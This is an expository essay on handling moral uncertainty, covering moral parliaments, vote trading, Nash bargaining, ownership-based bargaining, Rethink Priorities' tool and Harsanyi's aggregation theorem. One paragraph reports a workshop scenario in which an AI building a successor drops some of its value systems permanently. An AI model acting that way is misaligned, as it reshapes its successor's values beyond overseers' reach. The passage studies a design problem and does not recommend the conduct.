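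The human-centred delegates now offer to move 15 of their votes from the pie to the linguine if the delegates who prohibit pork move all 20 of theirs from the curry to the linguine. This reduces the pie's chance from 40% to 25%, which is all that the prohibiting delegates care about. The human-centred delegates now expect 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.575, so they gain too. The linguine has 65 votes and wins the count. The ten delegates who count all animals can't make a better offer, because they have no votes for the pie to withdraw. A unanimous vote for the curry would give the human-centred delegates their worst outcome, and they would not agree to it without getting something in return.

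The curry becomes more plausible if the parliament is also deciding other things. Dinner presumably matters much less to the human-centred delegates than which job Kira takes, so they might accept the curry in return for support on the job. When Newberry and Ord call some objections strong and others mild, they seem to be comparing a theory's objection on one issue with its concerns on other issues, since the parliament has no scale for comparing objections between theories. Greaves finds the same limitation in a version of the parliament based on bargaining theory, where the stakes affect the outcome when there are many issues to decide but not in a choice between two options.

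### The device applied to two bills

Vote trades across separate decisions are a harder test for the false lottery than compromises within one. Suppose the two sides in the previous section's example are the delegates of two moral theories, and each bill is worth +4 to one side and −1 to the other. Theory I's delegates have the majority and want bill 1, while theory II's delegates want bill 2. Theory II's delegates trade all their votes on bill 1 for the same number on bill 2. The table compares the payoffs the delegates expect from this trade with the payoffs they actually get under majority rule.

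| Delegates for I and II | Votes for bill 2 after the trade | Expected payoffs | Actual payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 80 | (3.2, 2.2) | (3, 3) |
| 70 and 30 | 60 | (3.4, 1.4) | (3, 3) |
| 80 and 20 | 40 | (3.6, 0.6) | (4, −1) |
| 90 and 10 | 20 | (3.8, −0.2) | (4, −1) |

With no trade, the actual payoffs would be (4, −1) in every row. When theory II has 40 delegates, the device works as intended and both bills pass. When theory II has 20 delegates, bill 2 gets 40 votes and fails. Theory II's delegates have then given up their votes on bill 1 for nothing, although they believed they were improving their position.

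Trading one for one doubles the minority's votes on the bill it cares about, so the minority needs more than a quarter of the delegates to win. Delegates who believe in the lottery would also accept the other rates from the previous section, from a quarter of a vote to four votes on bill 2 for each vote on bill 1. The minority needs more than 10% of the delegates at the rate most favourable to it, and more than 40% at the least favourable. The false lottery therefore lowers the threshold for a minority but doesn't remove it. A participant in the *Polymath* discussion noticed the underlying problem that a small enough minority could never win a vote between two options, however much it cared, and would never find this out.

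The majority can also object to the device. With 60 delegates, theory I gets 4 if they refuse to trade and 3 if they agree, so they would refuse if they knew the real rule. A defender can reply that the device is meant to remove the majority's power to refuse. The result at 80 to 20 is harder to defend, since small theories need the most protection from a majority.

With three theories, a trade can even leave a small theory worse off than not trading. Suppose the theories have 45, 35 and 20 delegates. Only the largest theory supports one bill, and only the smallest supports another. Each of these two again gains 4 if its own bill passes and loses 1 if the other's does. Without a trade, both bills fail. The smallest theory gives its 20 votes on the largest theory's bill in exchange for 20 votes on its own, and each side believes it has gained 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In the real count, the largest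 theory's bill passes with 65 votes and the smallest theory's bill fails with 40. The smallest theory loses 1 and gains nothing, because its 20 votes were needed to defeat the largest theory's bill.

A small theory can overcome the threshold by collecting votes from more decisions. If it has a share *w* of the votes on each of *k* decisions and trades one for one, it can assemble a share of up to *kw* on a single decision, capped at the whole parliament. It wins that decision if *k* is greater than 1/(2*w*). With 10% of the delegates, it needs at least six decisions. The utilitarians in the earlier example had ten, so they could be sure of the donation.

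Even then, delegates who believe in the lottery have no reason to aim for 51 votes. Suppose that the utilitarians had cared only about three causes, and equally about each. Their 100 votes would have had the same expected value in the lottery however they divided them. But in the real count, an even division would have put about 33 votes behind each cause and lost all three, whereas 51 votes for one cause would have secured it. If the lottery were real, the delegates would lose nothing in expectation by dividing their votes, but the person would have to accept whatever it selected.

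### What the model leaves open

Bostrom calls the parliament "a kind of metaphor" and does not think it is exactly correct. In a later comment, which the *Polymath* discussion reproduces, he acknowledges that he and Ord have no rule for setting the agenda. Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense to choose which motions the parliament considers. The length of the agenda may determine whether a small theory can win any decisions. A theory with 10% of the delegates can never win one by trading votes one for one if the parliament meets for five decisions at a time, but it can if the parliament meets for six.

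Newberry and Ord consider convening the parliament once, to settle every choice the person will ever make. This would give the delegates the most room for compromise and avoid arbitrary lines between decisions, but it would be impossible to carry out. They recommend using the parliament for decisions with significant moral stakes and reasonably clear options, and accept that a series of narrow decisions may fit together badly.

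Delegates have nothing to trade when the agenda contains only one choice between two options. A participant in the *Polymath* discussion imagines a person choosing between A and B. A is vastly worse than B under one moral theory but very slightly better under another, which the person finds a little more likely. The parliament therefore chooses A, a result the participant calls "pretty terrible". The participant adds that excluding such cases seems wrong, because someone might face one important decision on her deathbed.

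Others in the discussion propose ways around the problem. The delegates could negotiate before they know which decisions will arise, which amounts to restoring a long agenda. Or the modeller could add dummy bills that nobody will carry out, so that the delegates who care most about the real decision have something to trade. If they would lose the deathbed vote 51 to 49, they need to trade for only two votes. The participant who suggests dummy bills admits that the idea is ugly, and it would mean deceiving the delegates about the agenda as well as the voting rule.

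Bostrom and Ord also want to stipulate that delegates do not engage in blackmail, but they have no full definition of it. Refusing to support a bill without getting something in return is ordinary bargaining, so the ban has to cover something narrower. It could forbid delegates to threaten any vote they would not have cast had there been no negotiations. This would rule out threatening to vote against a harmless bill just to win a concession. But a delegate could still propose a new option that others would hate and then offer to withdraw it, so a ban on blackmail also requires rules about who may propose what.

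One commenter attributes the problem to the delegates' intelligence, since they may think of forms of pressure that the modeller did not anticipate. The commenter suggests replacing the delegates' judgment with a fixed procedure for deciding which deals to accept. This would make the parliament more predictable, but the modeller would have to do most of the moral reasoning while designing the procedure.

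Some motions could permanently remove delegates from the parliament. A participant in two workshops in Boston describes an AI system whose values come from several value systems that vote. The AI is building a more powerful successor and considers giving it only some of those value systems. The delegates for the included systems vote in favour, and if they have a majority, the others permanently lose their representation. Workshop participants tried several voting systems and found none that reliably prevented this. A person could face a similar choice when considering a step that would permanently change her convictions.

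Newberry and Ord admit that political theorists don't agree on what the best parliament is, so completing the model might be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. They regard this as a challenge rather than a decisive objection. Their framework can also describe other methods for handling moral uncertainty as parliaments with different rules. For example, following one's most probable theory is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power.

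### Parliaments in use

Few people have tried to build a working moral parliament. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue for a parliamentary approach to giving AI systems acceptable values and suggest ways to develop and test it. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, describes a system in which language models act as an ethics panel and debate medical dilemmas, such as which patients should get scarce ventilators. Some members represent moral theories, as delegates do, but others represent people with a stake in the decision, such as disability rights advocates, so the panel is closer to a public consultation than to one person's credence divided among moral theories.

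*Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool* (Shiller 2024) announced the most developed implementation, a website for donors built by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. A user chooses worldviews and gives each a number of delegates according to her credence in it. The tool describes each worldview by the importance, from 0 to 1, that it attaches to various things. The Kantian worldview, for instance, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, and gives some weight to justice but none to pleasure. The user also selects from 19 hypothetical charitable projects, which differ in whom they help, how much good they could do and how likely they are to succeed. The tool uses these figures to calculate how strongly each worldview supports each project, then divides a budget among the projects by a method the user selects.

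Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains how the tool settles some questions Bostrom left open. For most methods, the agenda is every way of dividing the budget among the selected projects, in steps of a certain size. Delegates can't vote strategically. To justify this, Rethink Priorities quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who argues that a person who misrepresented one of her own theories would only be deceiving herself. The tool does not represent deals in which one side gives something up now and the other does so later, and Rethink Priorities leaves open whether worldviews should be able to extort concessions from one another.

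The voting methods that Rethink Priorities describes do not include the false lottery, and delegates do not trade votes under them. In approval voting, each delegate approves every allocation that gives its worldview at least a certain fraction (80% by default) of the value it would get from its ideal allocation, and the allocation with the most approvals wins. The tool also assumes by default that money has diminishing returns, with a project's value to a worldview growing with the square root of its funding.

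These settings can affect the result as much as the delegates do. Suppose two worldviews each care about only one project, and the projects are different. With the fraction at 80%, a worldview approves an allocation only if its project receives at least 64% of the budget (0.8² = 0.64). No allocation can satisfy both, so the worldview with more delegates wins. If the user lowers the fraction to 70%, each project needs only 49%, and both worldviews approve an equal split. The smaller worldview's project goes from at most 36% of the budget to about half, although nobody's credences or values have changed.

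A method called Moral Marketplace uses no voting. Each worldview receives a share of the budget in proportion to its delegates and spends it as it likes. A worldview with 10% of the delegates controls 10% of the money without having to reach any threshold, which is much of what the lottery was supposed to achieve in a parliament. But the method only works for things that can be divided, so it could not settle a choice like Kira's.

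Rethink Priorities also used the tool to model the effective altruism movement, which seeks the most effective ways of doing good. The delegates chose among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Two-thirds of them represented forms of utilitarianism, in line with a 2019 survey of the movement. When only the largest worldview counted, most of the money went to preventing catastrophes. A weighted sum divided the budget between shrimp welfare and AI projects. Ranked-choice voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-choice votes, favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting spread the money over several causes, and Moral Marketplace spread it more widely still.

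Rethink Priorities also tested a hypothetical charity, the Cassandra Fund, which tries to raise public awareness of existential threats so that governments will pass safety laws. The fund did poorly under several methods at first. When Rethink Priorities multiplied the assumed size of its benefits by ten, the fund became a favourite under the weighted sum and a bargaining method, but not under approval voting. The same delegates' recommendations therefore depended heavily on both the choice of method and the factual assumptions.

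The results are better evidence of how the methods differ than of what donors should do. Rethink Priorities chose the default sizes of the projects' benefits partly so that each worldview would rank the projects in an intuitively reasonable order. Its researchers spent many hours discussing the settings and found it hard to agree. They also doubt that numerical scores adequately represent theories concerned mainly with what is permissible, whose delegates might behave quite differently in a parliament.

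Rethink Priorities has since adapted the tool to narrower questions. In 2025 it published *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements*, which allocates money among hypothetical public health projects. To isolate disagreements about values, it assumes that all the projects would do about the same amount of good in the view of someone who valued all their effects. Another version divides resources among ways of building a social movement. Rethink Priorities offers this version as a template and does not endorse some of its key settings.

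## Bargaining over outcomes in place of votes

Once the delegates in a moral parliament have made a deal they will all keep, the vote only confirms it. A modeller could therefore skip the vote and work out the deal directly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do this with bargaining theory, the branch of economics that studies how people divide the gains from cooperating. They prefer it to voting theory partly because bargaining theory takes account of how strongly each moral theory favours one option over another, as well as how it ranks them.

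### The Nash bargaining solution

The players in their model are the moral theories in which a person has some credence. Each theory assigns a utility to every option open to her, including lotteries between options. The model also needs a *disagreement point*, which is what each theory would receive without a deal. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the option that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^(*p*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^(*p*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ)^(*p*ₙ),

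where *u*ᵢ is the option's utility for theory *i*, *d*ᵢ is that theory's utility at the disagreement point and *p*ᵢ is the person's credence in it. An option is eligible only if it leaves no theory worse off than it would be without a deal.

The formula determines which bargain the subagents reach, which the voting rules left open. In the earlier example of two bills, subagents I and II expected 2 and 1 from the lottery if they didn't trade, and could reach any bargain from (3.5, 1) to (3, 3). The table applies the formula to three of these bargains, with exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 to match the subagents' 60 and 40 votes.

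| Votes II gives and receives | Payoffs | Gains | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for 10 | (3.5, 1) | 1.5 and 0 | 0 |
| 40 for 40 | (3.2, 2.2) | 1.2 and 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 40 for 60 | (3, 3) | 1 and 2 | 1.32 |

The last bargain, in which both bills are certain to pass, has the highest product of all the possible outcomes.

The reason for multiplying the gains comes from John Nash's 1950 proof. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) lists the four conditions from which he derived the rule. Rescaling a player's utilities must not change the outcome. The outcome must allow no Pareto improvement. Players in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an option that the players would not have chosen must not change their choice. Only maximizing the product of the gains, with equal exponents, meets all four conditions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt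 use unequal exponents so that a theory's influence depends on the person's credence in it.

The rule needs no common scale between theories. If we multiply all of one theory's utilities by ten, the product for every option grows by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The ranking also doesn't depend on how finely we divide the theories. Someone with 20% credence in each of two identical versions of a theory gets the same answer as someone with 40% credence in a single version, because *x*^0.2 × *x*^0.2 = *x*^0.4.

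This insensitivity to scale has an awkward consequence, which Greaves lists as an open problem. Suppose a person has a little credence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. That theory never gains anything from a deal, so one factor in the product is always zero and every eligible option ties. We could leave the theory out, since it has nothing to lose. But if it had even the faintest preference between outcomes, it would have its full weight in the bargaining, because the rule treats faint preferences the same as strong ones in the same proportions.

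### What happens without a deal

In ordinary bargaining, the disagreement point is what would in fact happen without a deal. If a buyer and a seller can't agree on the price of a house, the seller keeps it. There may be no such fact for moral theories, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest picking whichever disagreement point gives sensible advice. They consider three main candidates.

One candidate is the *random dictator point*, where a lottery picks a theory with probability equal to the person's credence in it, and she does whatever that theory ranks highest. The second gives each theory the lowest utility it could receive from any available option. There may be no single option that is this bad for every theory, so this point may be impossible to reach. The third is an outcome fixed independently of the theories, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

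The choice of disagreement point matters because a theory with little to gain from a deal is in a strong bargaining position. In the two-bill example, the random dictator point is the same as the lottery without a trade, and the subagents agree to pass both bills. If the disagreement point is the result under simple majority rule, subagent I already has its best outcome, 4, and won't accept any deal. If it is the result under a two-thirds threshold, both subagents start at 0 and again agree to pass both bills. A modeller who replaces voting with bargaining therefore still has to make much the same decision as one who chooses a voting rule.

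Basing the disagreement point on the worst available outcomes can also let options that nobody wants affect the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Abdullah, who awards charitable grants and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts the welfare of all sentient creatures and one that counts only that of humans. The table shows how much good each application would do according to each theory.

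| Application | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are plainly not a serious contender. Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two theories. Without the rat experiments, the worst outcomes are 10 and 0, and the formula selects the disease project. With them, the worst outcomes are −50 and 0, and the formula selects the cash transfers. The threat of the rat experiments weakens the bargaining position of the theory that gives weight to rats. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt can avoid this by taking the worst outcomes only from options that have no Pareto improvement, which excludes the rat experiments.

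If the disagreement point is bad enough, a theory with very little credence can determine the choice. Suppose a person has 99% credence in one theory and 1% in another, and each theory has a favourite option worth 1 to itself and 0 to the other. If failing to agree would leave the first theory at −100 and the second at 0, the formula selects the second theory's favourite. The first theory gains 101 from its own favourite and 100 from the other option, a small relative difference, while the second gains 1 from its own favourite and nothing from the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for such cases. They think the Nash rule is less vulnerable to this problem than a weighted sum, but they don't claim it is immune.

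### Jenny's two choices

The example of Jenny best shows how bargaining resembles vote trading. She faces two unrelated decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one but gives far more weight to reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favours helping the homeless but gives far more weight to not killing. In each cell of the table, the first number is the utilitarian payoff and the second is the common-sense payoff.

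| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats the decisions separately, each is a choice between two options that the theories rank in opposite orders. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that in such a case, with the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, the Nash solution selects each theory's preferred option with a probability equal to the person's credence in that theory. Jenny should therefore toss a fair coin for each decision. All four combinations are then equally likely, so the expected payoffs are (10 + 9 − 9 − 10)/4 = 0 for utilitarianism and (−10 + 9 − 9 + 10)/4 = 0 for common-sense morality. There is a one in four chance that she will kill someone and give the money to homeless people, which has a payoff of −9 for each theory, although another combination has a payoff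 of 9 for both.

If she treats the decisions as one choice among four options, each theory's worst outcome among the options worth considering is −10. Letting two die and reducing extinction risk gives each theory 9, a gain of 19. With exponents of one half, the product of the gains is 19^0.5 × 19^0.5 = 19. The coin tosses score 10, and either theory's favourite combination scores 0 because the other theory gains nothing. The bargain therefore selects (9, 9) with certainty.

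We can describe the same deal as a vote trade. Suppose a parliament uses proportional chances voting and has 50 delegates for each theory. Without a trade, each decision is an even lottery. If the utilitarian delegates give their 50 votes on killing to the common-sense delegates in return for 50 votes on the donation, each side loses 0.5 on the issue it cares less about and gains 9.5 on the other, so its total rises from 0 to 9.

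With the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, the bargain is also robust to changes in Jenny's credences, staying at (9, 9) as long as her credence in utilitarianism is between 5% and 95%. With the random dictator point, which Greaves used when she presented the same payoffs in a talk, this range shrinks to roughly 20% to 80%, because credence affects both the exponents and the disagreement point. At 90% credence in utilitarianism, Jenny should let the two die under the worst-outcomes version, but under the random dictator version she should use a lottery with a 71% chance of killing the one.

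Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are more troubled by the difference between two coin tosses and one bargain. A theory of choice is useful only if a person can apply it to a manageable part of her life and get roughly the answer she would get by considering the whole. Nobody can consider all her lifetime choices at once, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no principled way to mark off a smaller part. A parliament has the same difficulty deciding which choices to put on its agenda. A weighted sum avoids the problem when every theory treats the decisions as independent, because each decision can then be evaluated separately.

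### Compromises, split budgets and coin tosses

The Nash rule tends to choose options that are fairly good according to every theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with two theories that disagree completely about which option is best and which is worst. One option gives them (1, 0), another gives (0, 1) and a compromise gives (0.7, 0.7). With the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, the rule selects the compromise whenever the credence in each theory is between 30% and 70%. If the compromise weren't available, the rule would select a lottery between the two extremes.

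Many people want a similar compromise when they give to charity. In another of their examples, James is torn between a theory that favours relieving poverty and one that favours animal welfare. Suppose each theory's utility equals the fraction of his budget that goes to its preferred cause. If his credence in the first theory is *p* and he gives a fraction *x* to poverty relief, the product is *x*^*p* × (1 − *x*)^(1 − *p*), which is highest when *x* equals *p*. If he is 70% confident in the first theory, he should give 70% of the money to poverty relief.

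But under the formula, this split is just as good as a lottery that sends the whole budget to poverty with a probability of 70% and to animals otherwise. Both give the first theory an expected utility of 0.7 and the second 0.3. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin. If they are right, the formula doesn't capture why those people want to split. One defence of the coin is that if many donors tossed one, the total would be divided in about the right proportions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this defence concerns coordination between donors, and that we should first work out what one uncertain person ought to do.

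Favoring lotteries also violates *independence*, an axiom of expected utility theory. It requires that if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery with some chance of A is at least as good as the same lottery with B in A's place. Suppose James has equal credence in the two theories. Giving everything to poverty and giving everything to animals both have a product of zero, so they rank equally. Independence then implies that a coin toss between them is no better than giving everything to poverty. But the coin toss has a product of one half, so it ranks strictly higher under the Nash rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this violation as an objection in itself, because any method that genuinely differs from a weighted sum must violate one of the axioms.

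In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of the weighted sum. Their main reasons were that its results depend on which decisions a person bundles together and that it treats real compromises and lotteries as equally good. They thought the best argument against their conclusion was that bargaining gives less power to improbable theories with enormous stakes. The final version, published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, is softer. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that it describes bargaining as not obviously superior to a weighted sum but adds "neither is it clearly inferior". Greaves and Cotton-Barratt still raise the worries about bundling and randomising, but they count them less heavily against bargaining.

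### Giving each subagent something of its own

Several philosophers have tried to solve the disagreement-point problem by giving each subagent resources to fall back on. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) divides a person's money and time among subagents in proportion to her credence in the theory each one represents. Subagents can trade with one another, and any that makes no deal spends its share on its own priorities.

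Plant describes the outcomes informally. Suppose someone has 60% credence in a theory that gives priority to preventing human extinction and 40% in one that gives priority to relieving global poverty. Neither subagent can offer the other a deal it would prefer to spending its own share, so the person divides her donations 60 to 40. A subagent with a tiny share can't take over the rest of the budget, however much it thinks is at stake. Someone with 10% credence in Peter Singer's view that the rich should give away most of what they have would give about a tenth of her resources, or slightly more if her other subagents also gave something.

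Two subagents that would spend their money on opposing causes do better if they cooperate. Plant imagines one that wants to save as many lives as possible and another that thinks the Earth is overpopulated. If they have equal shares, their efforts cancel out, and both would rather fund poverty relief. He suggests that if the first had £1,000 and the second only £1, they might not reach a deal, because the first would hardly notice the opposition. But they could still agree to move £1 each to poverty relief, which would leave both better off because those two pounds would otherwise cancel out.

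Plant has more trouble with choices that a person cannot divide, such as whether to eat meat or salad. On one view, ordering some of each would still do serious wrong to animals, and a lottery would not account for how much more is at stake on that view. He proposes a deal over time, in which the subagent that is indifferent to meat-eating accepts the salad in exchange for something later, such as more hours of charity work. The deal works only if the person later does that work.

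Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* also starts with donations. A banker has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Lloyd thinks it plausible that she should divide her donations 60 to 40, but he shows that the Nash rule reliably recommends this only when both theories value every dollar equally. Suppose the health theory's utility grows with the square root of its share, while the other theory's utility grows in direct proportion to its share. The Nash rule then gives health 3/7 of the money, or about 43%, with the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, and about 50% with the random dictator point. Health gets less than 60% because the health theory is averse to risk and would accept a smaller certain share in place of a gamble.

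If the health subagent owns 60% of the money, this no longer happens. It can spend its 60% on health without asking anyone. Any other division would leave one of the subagents worse off, so they have no reason to make a deal and the 60 to 40 split stands. They also would not agree to replace the split with a weighted coin flip, because that would benefit neither of them.

Lloyd's subagents can hold rights to make decisions as well as shares of resources. They can make contracts, including contracts about the future, and one subagent can pay another not to use a decision right in a way the payer considers harmful. Lloyd argues that such payments make each subagent take account of the harm it does by another's standards, since acting harmfully means losing the payment. He also points out that, as in vote trading, a subagent can gain influence over the choices that matter most to it by giving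 up influence elsewhere. A drawback of the payments is that a subagent whose favourite projects happen to offend the others will have more to sell than an equally credible subagent with inoffensive projects.

Kaczmarek and colleagues, including Plant and Lloyd, combine ownership with Nash's formula in Moral Marketplace Theory. Credences determine how much each subagent owns. The gains in Nash's formula then have equal exponents, so credence affects the calculation only through ownership. The Moral Marketplace setting in Rethink Priorities' tool also gives each worldview a budget, but without the bargaining.

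In one of their examples, Jane wants to give away her savings. She is torn equally between total utilitarianism, on which she should fund fertility treatment so that more people will be born, and anti-natalism, on which she should fund contraception because it is wrong to create people. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions she gives to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets, the utilitarian payoff is 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* and the anti-natalist payoff is −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*. Without a deal, each subagent spends its half on its own cause and both get 0. The Nash solution is to spend everything on malaria nets, which gives both of them 3.

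With the same figures, the deal changes when credences are unequal. If Jane has 80% credence in utilitarianism, the payoffs without a deal are 6 for the utilitarian subagent and −6 for the anti-natalist one. The utilitarian subagent won't agree to spend everything on nets, but it will agree to spend less on fertility treatment if the anti-natalist subagent stops funding contraception. The formula gives about 56% of the money to fertility treatment and 44% to nets, for payoffs of roughly 6.9 and −4.3. Both subagents gain, although the anti-natalist one would still have preferred Jane to keep her money.

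For choices that a person cannot divide, each subagent gets a lottery ticket in place of money. Its chance of winning equals the person's credence in its theory, and the winner decides what she does, subject to any contracts it has made. This lottery is the random dictator point again. Kaczmarek and colleagues apply it to a flooded mine with ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. One theory values the two species equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. With equal credences, the lottery's expected value, measured in giraffes, is 15 under the first theory and 7.5 under the second. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, so the subagents agree to do that.

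Some choices offer no such compromise. Suppose a person has 10% credence in a theory that requires her to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. The lottery gives her a 10% chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about whether this is acceptable. One finds it plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, essentially the false lottery of the moral parliament, in which the person does whatever has the highest probability after the bargaining, so she does not push the man.

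The table compares what the four proposals give each subagent.

| Proposal | What a subagent owns | What it can exchange | Without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and Cotton-Barratt | Nothing; credence sets its exponent | Support for an outcome | Left to the modeller |
| Plant | A share of money and time | Its share, or later favours | Each spends its own share |
| Lloyd | A share of resources, and decision rights | Resources, rights and contracts | Each uses what it owns |
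| Kaczmarek and colleagues | A share of resources, or a lottery ticket | Promises about how to use either | Each spends its share, or the lottery winner decides |

Ownership fixes the disagreement point, but only by stipulation. The bargaining itself provides no argument that 60% credence in a theory entitles it to 60% of the money. Kaczmarek and colleagues appeal to the intuition that splitting is appropriate and to its use in philanthropy, where Open Philanthropy has divided large sums among different worldviews. The intuition is strongest for money, because a person can divide it and each theory can use its share without interfering with the others. Property rights are less helpful in an isolated decision such as the trolley case, where no theory can own part of the result.

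Ownership doesn't settle how Jenny should bundle her decisions either. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that a person's options in any situation are the plans she is able to decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should treat them as one choice and arrive at (9, 9). She can't decide now on every action for the rest of her life, so under this theory she doesn't have to. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open exactly what it takes to be able to decide on a plan.

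Their answer gives a reason for stopping short of a whole life, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had thought would always be arbitrary. It also makes the verdict depend on how well a person can plan. Two people with the same credences and the same decisions ahead of them could reach different verdicts because one can keep more of those decisions in mind. And if Jenny learned about the donation only after she had dealt with the killing, she could no longer make both decisions together. Her common-sense subagent would have to get its way on the killing first and concede the donation later.

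## Adding up weighted preferences without trading

Jenny could reach (9, 9) without bargaining if she could put both theories' payoffs on one scale and add them. Suppose she treats the payoffs in the earlier table as comparable and gives each theory a weight of 50%. Letting the two die instead of killing the one raises common-sense morality's payoff by 19 and lowers utilitarianism's by 1, so she lets them die. Reducing extinction risk raises utilitarianism's payoff by 19 and lowers common-sense morality's by 1, so she does that too. She would choose the same way even if she learned about the donation years after the first decision, and neither subagent has to trust the other to return a favour. Any weight on utilitarianism between 5% and 95% gives the same result.

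A weighted sum counts the strength of each subagent's preferences directly, so subagents don't need to trade votes to shift their influence to the decisions they care about most. Newberry and Ord describe this method as a parliament with range voting, in which each delegate scores every option, the option with the highest total wins, and nobody may make deals or vote strategically.

### Harsanyi's theorem

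The main theoretical argument for a weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was concerned with a society of people, but his aggregation theorem applies to any group whose members have preferences among gambles. It has three premises:

1. Each member's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
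2. The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
3. If every member finds two gambles equally good, the group does too.

It follows that the group's utility function has the form

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*,

where *u*ᵢ is the utility function of member *i*, and the weights *w*ᵢ and the number *b* are constants. The third premise alone allows zero or negative weights. To make every weight positive, we can add that the group prefers any gamble that is better for some members and worse for none.

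Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the proof using fruit in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so we can set a banana at 1 and a coconut at 0 on each of their scales. An apple is worth *a* to Ann, and a strawberry is worth *s* to Bob. Suppose the group compares two gambles, each decided by a coin toss. In the first, either Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or both get coconuts. In the second, either Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, or Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both gambles, so the group must find the gambles equally good.

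If the group values two coconuts at 0 and ranks gambles by expected utility, the value of giving both people their nicer fruit must therefore equal the value of giving only Ann hers plus the value of giving only Bob his. When only Ann is affected, the group's ranking has to match hers, so her apple counts in proportion to *a*. Bob's strawberry likewise counts in proportion to *s*. The total is *wa* + *vs*, where *w* and *v* don't depend on which fruits they get. This proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur with any outcome for Bob. The theorem holds without that assumption, but more than one set of weights may then fit.

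*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online post about how an AI should combine a population's preferences, uses the theorem to argue that any method other than adding up weighted preferences risks a choice that everyone opposes. Suppose every member is indifferent between A and B, but the AI prefers B because it also cares about something else, such as equality. If A then gains a tiny chance of something everyone wants, every member will prefer A, but the AI will still choose B if the chance is small enough. A person who considers something besides her subagents' preferences could also choose an option that all of them oppose.

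The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the opening example of the trip and the course, multiplying the saving subagent's figures by ten changed the total for doing both from positive to negative. Giving that subagent ten times the weight of the others has the same effect, and the agent satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises with either set of weights.

For people, we can get further by requiring impartiality. If it makes no moral difference when Ann and Bob swap levels of well-being, their utilities must count equally on a shared scale. This only works if we can compare their levels of well-being. Moral theories don't have levels of well-being to swap, and a person's credences are supposed to give the theories unequal influence. Harsanyi thought that a rational moral agent must act as if she could compare utilities between people, even if she lacked the facts to do so. Gustafsson and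 Kowalczyk agree with him that the theorem neither assumes nor proves that such comparisons are possible.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had only found a convenient way to represent preferences. Suppose we value well-being by its square root. Two people with 5 units each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with none have about 3.2, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. A sum of utilities therefore need not be a sum of well-being. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply by starting with a separate utilitarian ranking of riskless options and proving that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank social outcomes by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. Sen's objection matters less for subagents, whose utilities are only meant to represent their preferences. But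 even if Fleurbaey and Mongin are right, the agent still has to find the weights elsewhere.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

For moral theories, it seems natural to use credences as the weights. The *choiceworthiness* of an option according to a theory is how strongly the theory favours choosing it. If a person has credence *p*ᵢ in theory *i*, the *expected choiceworthiness* of option A is

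*p*₁*C*₁(A) + *p*₂*C*₂(A) + … + *p*ₙ*C*ₙ(A),

where *C*ᵢ(A) is its choiceworthiness according to theory *i*. She should choose the option with the highest total.

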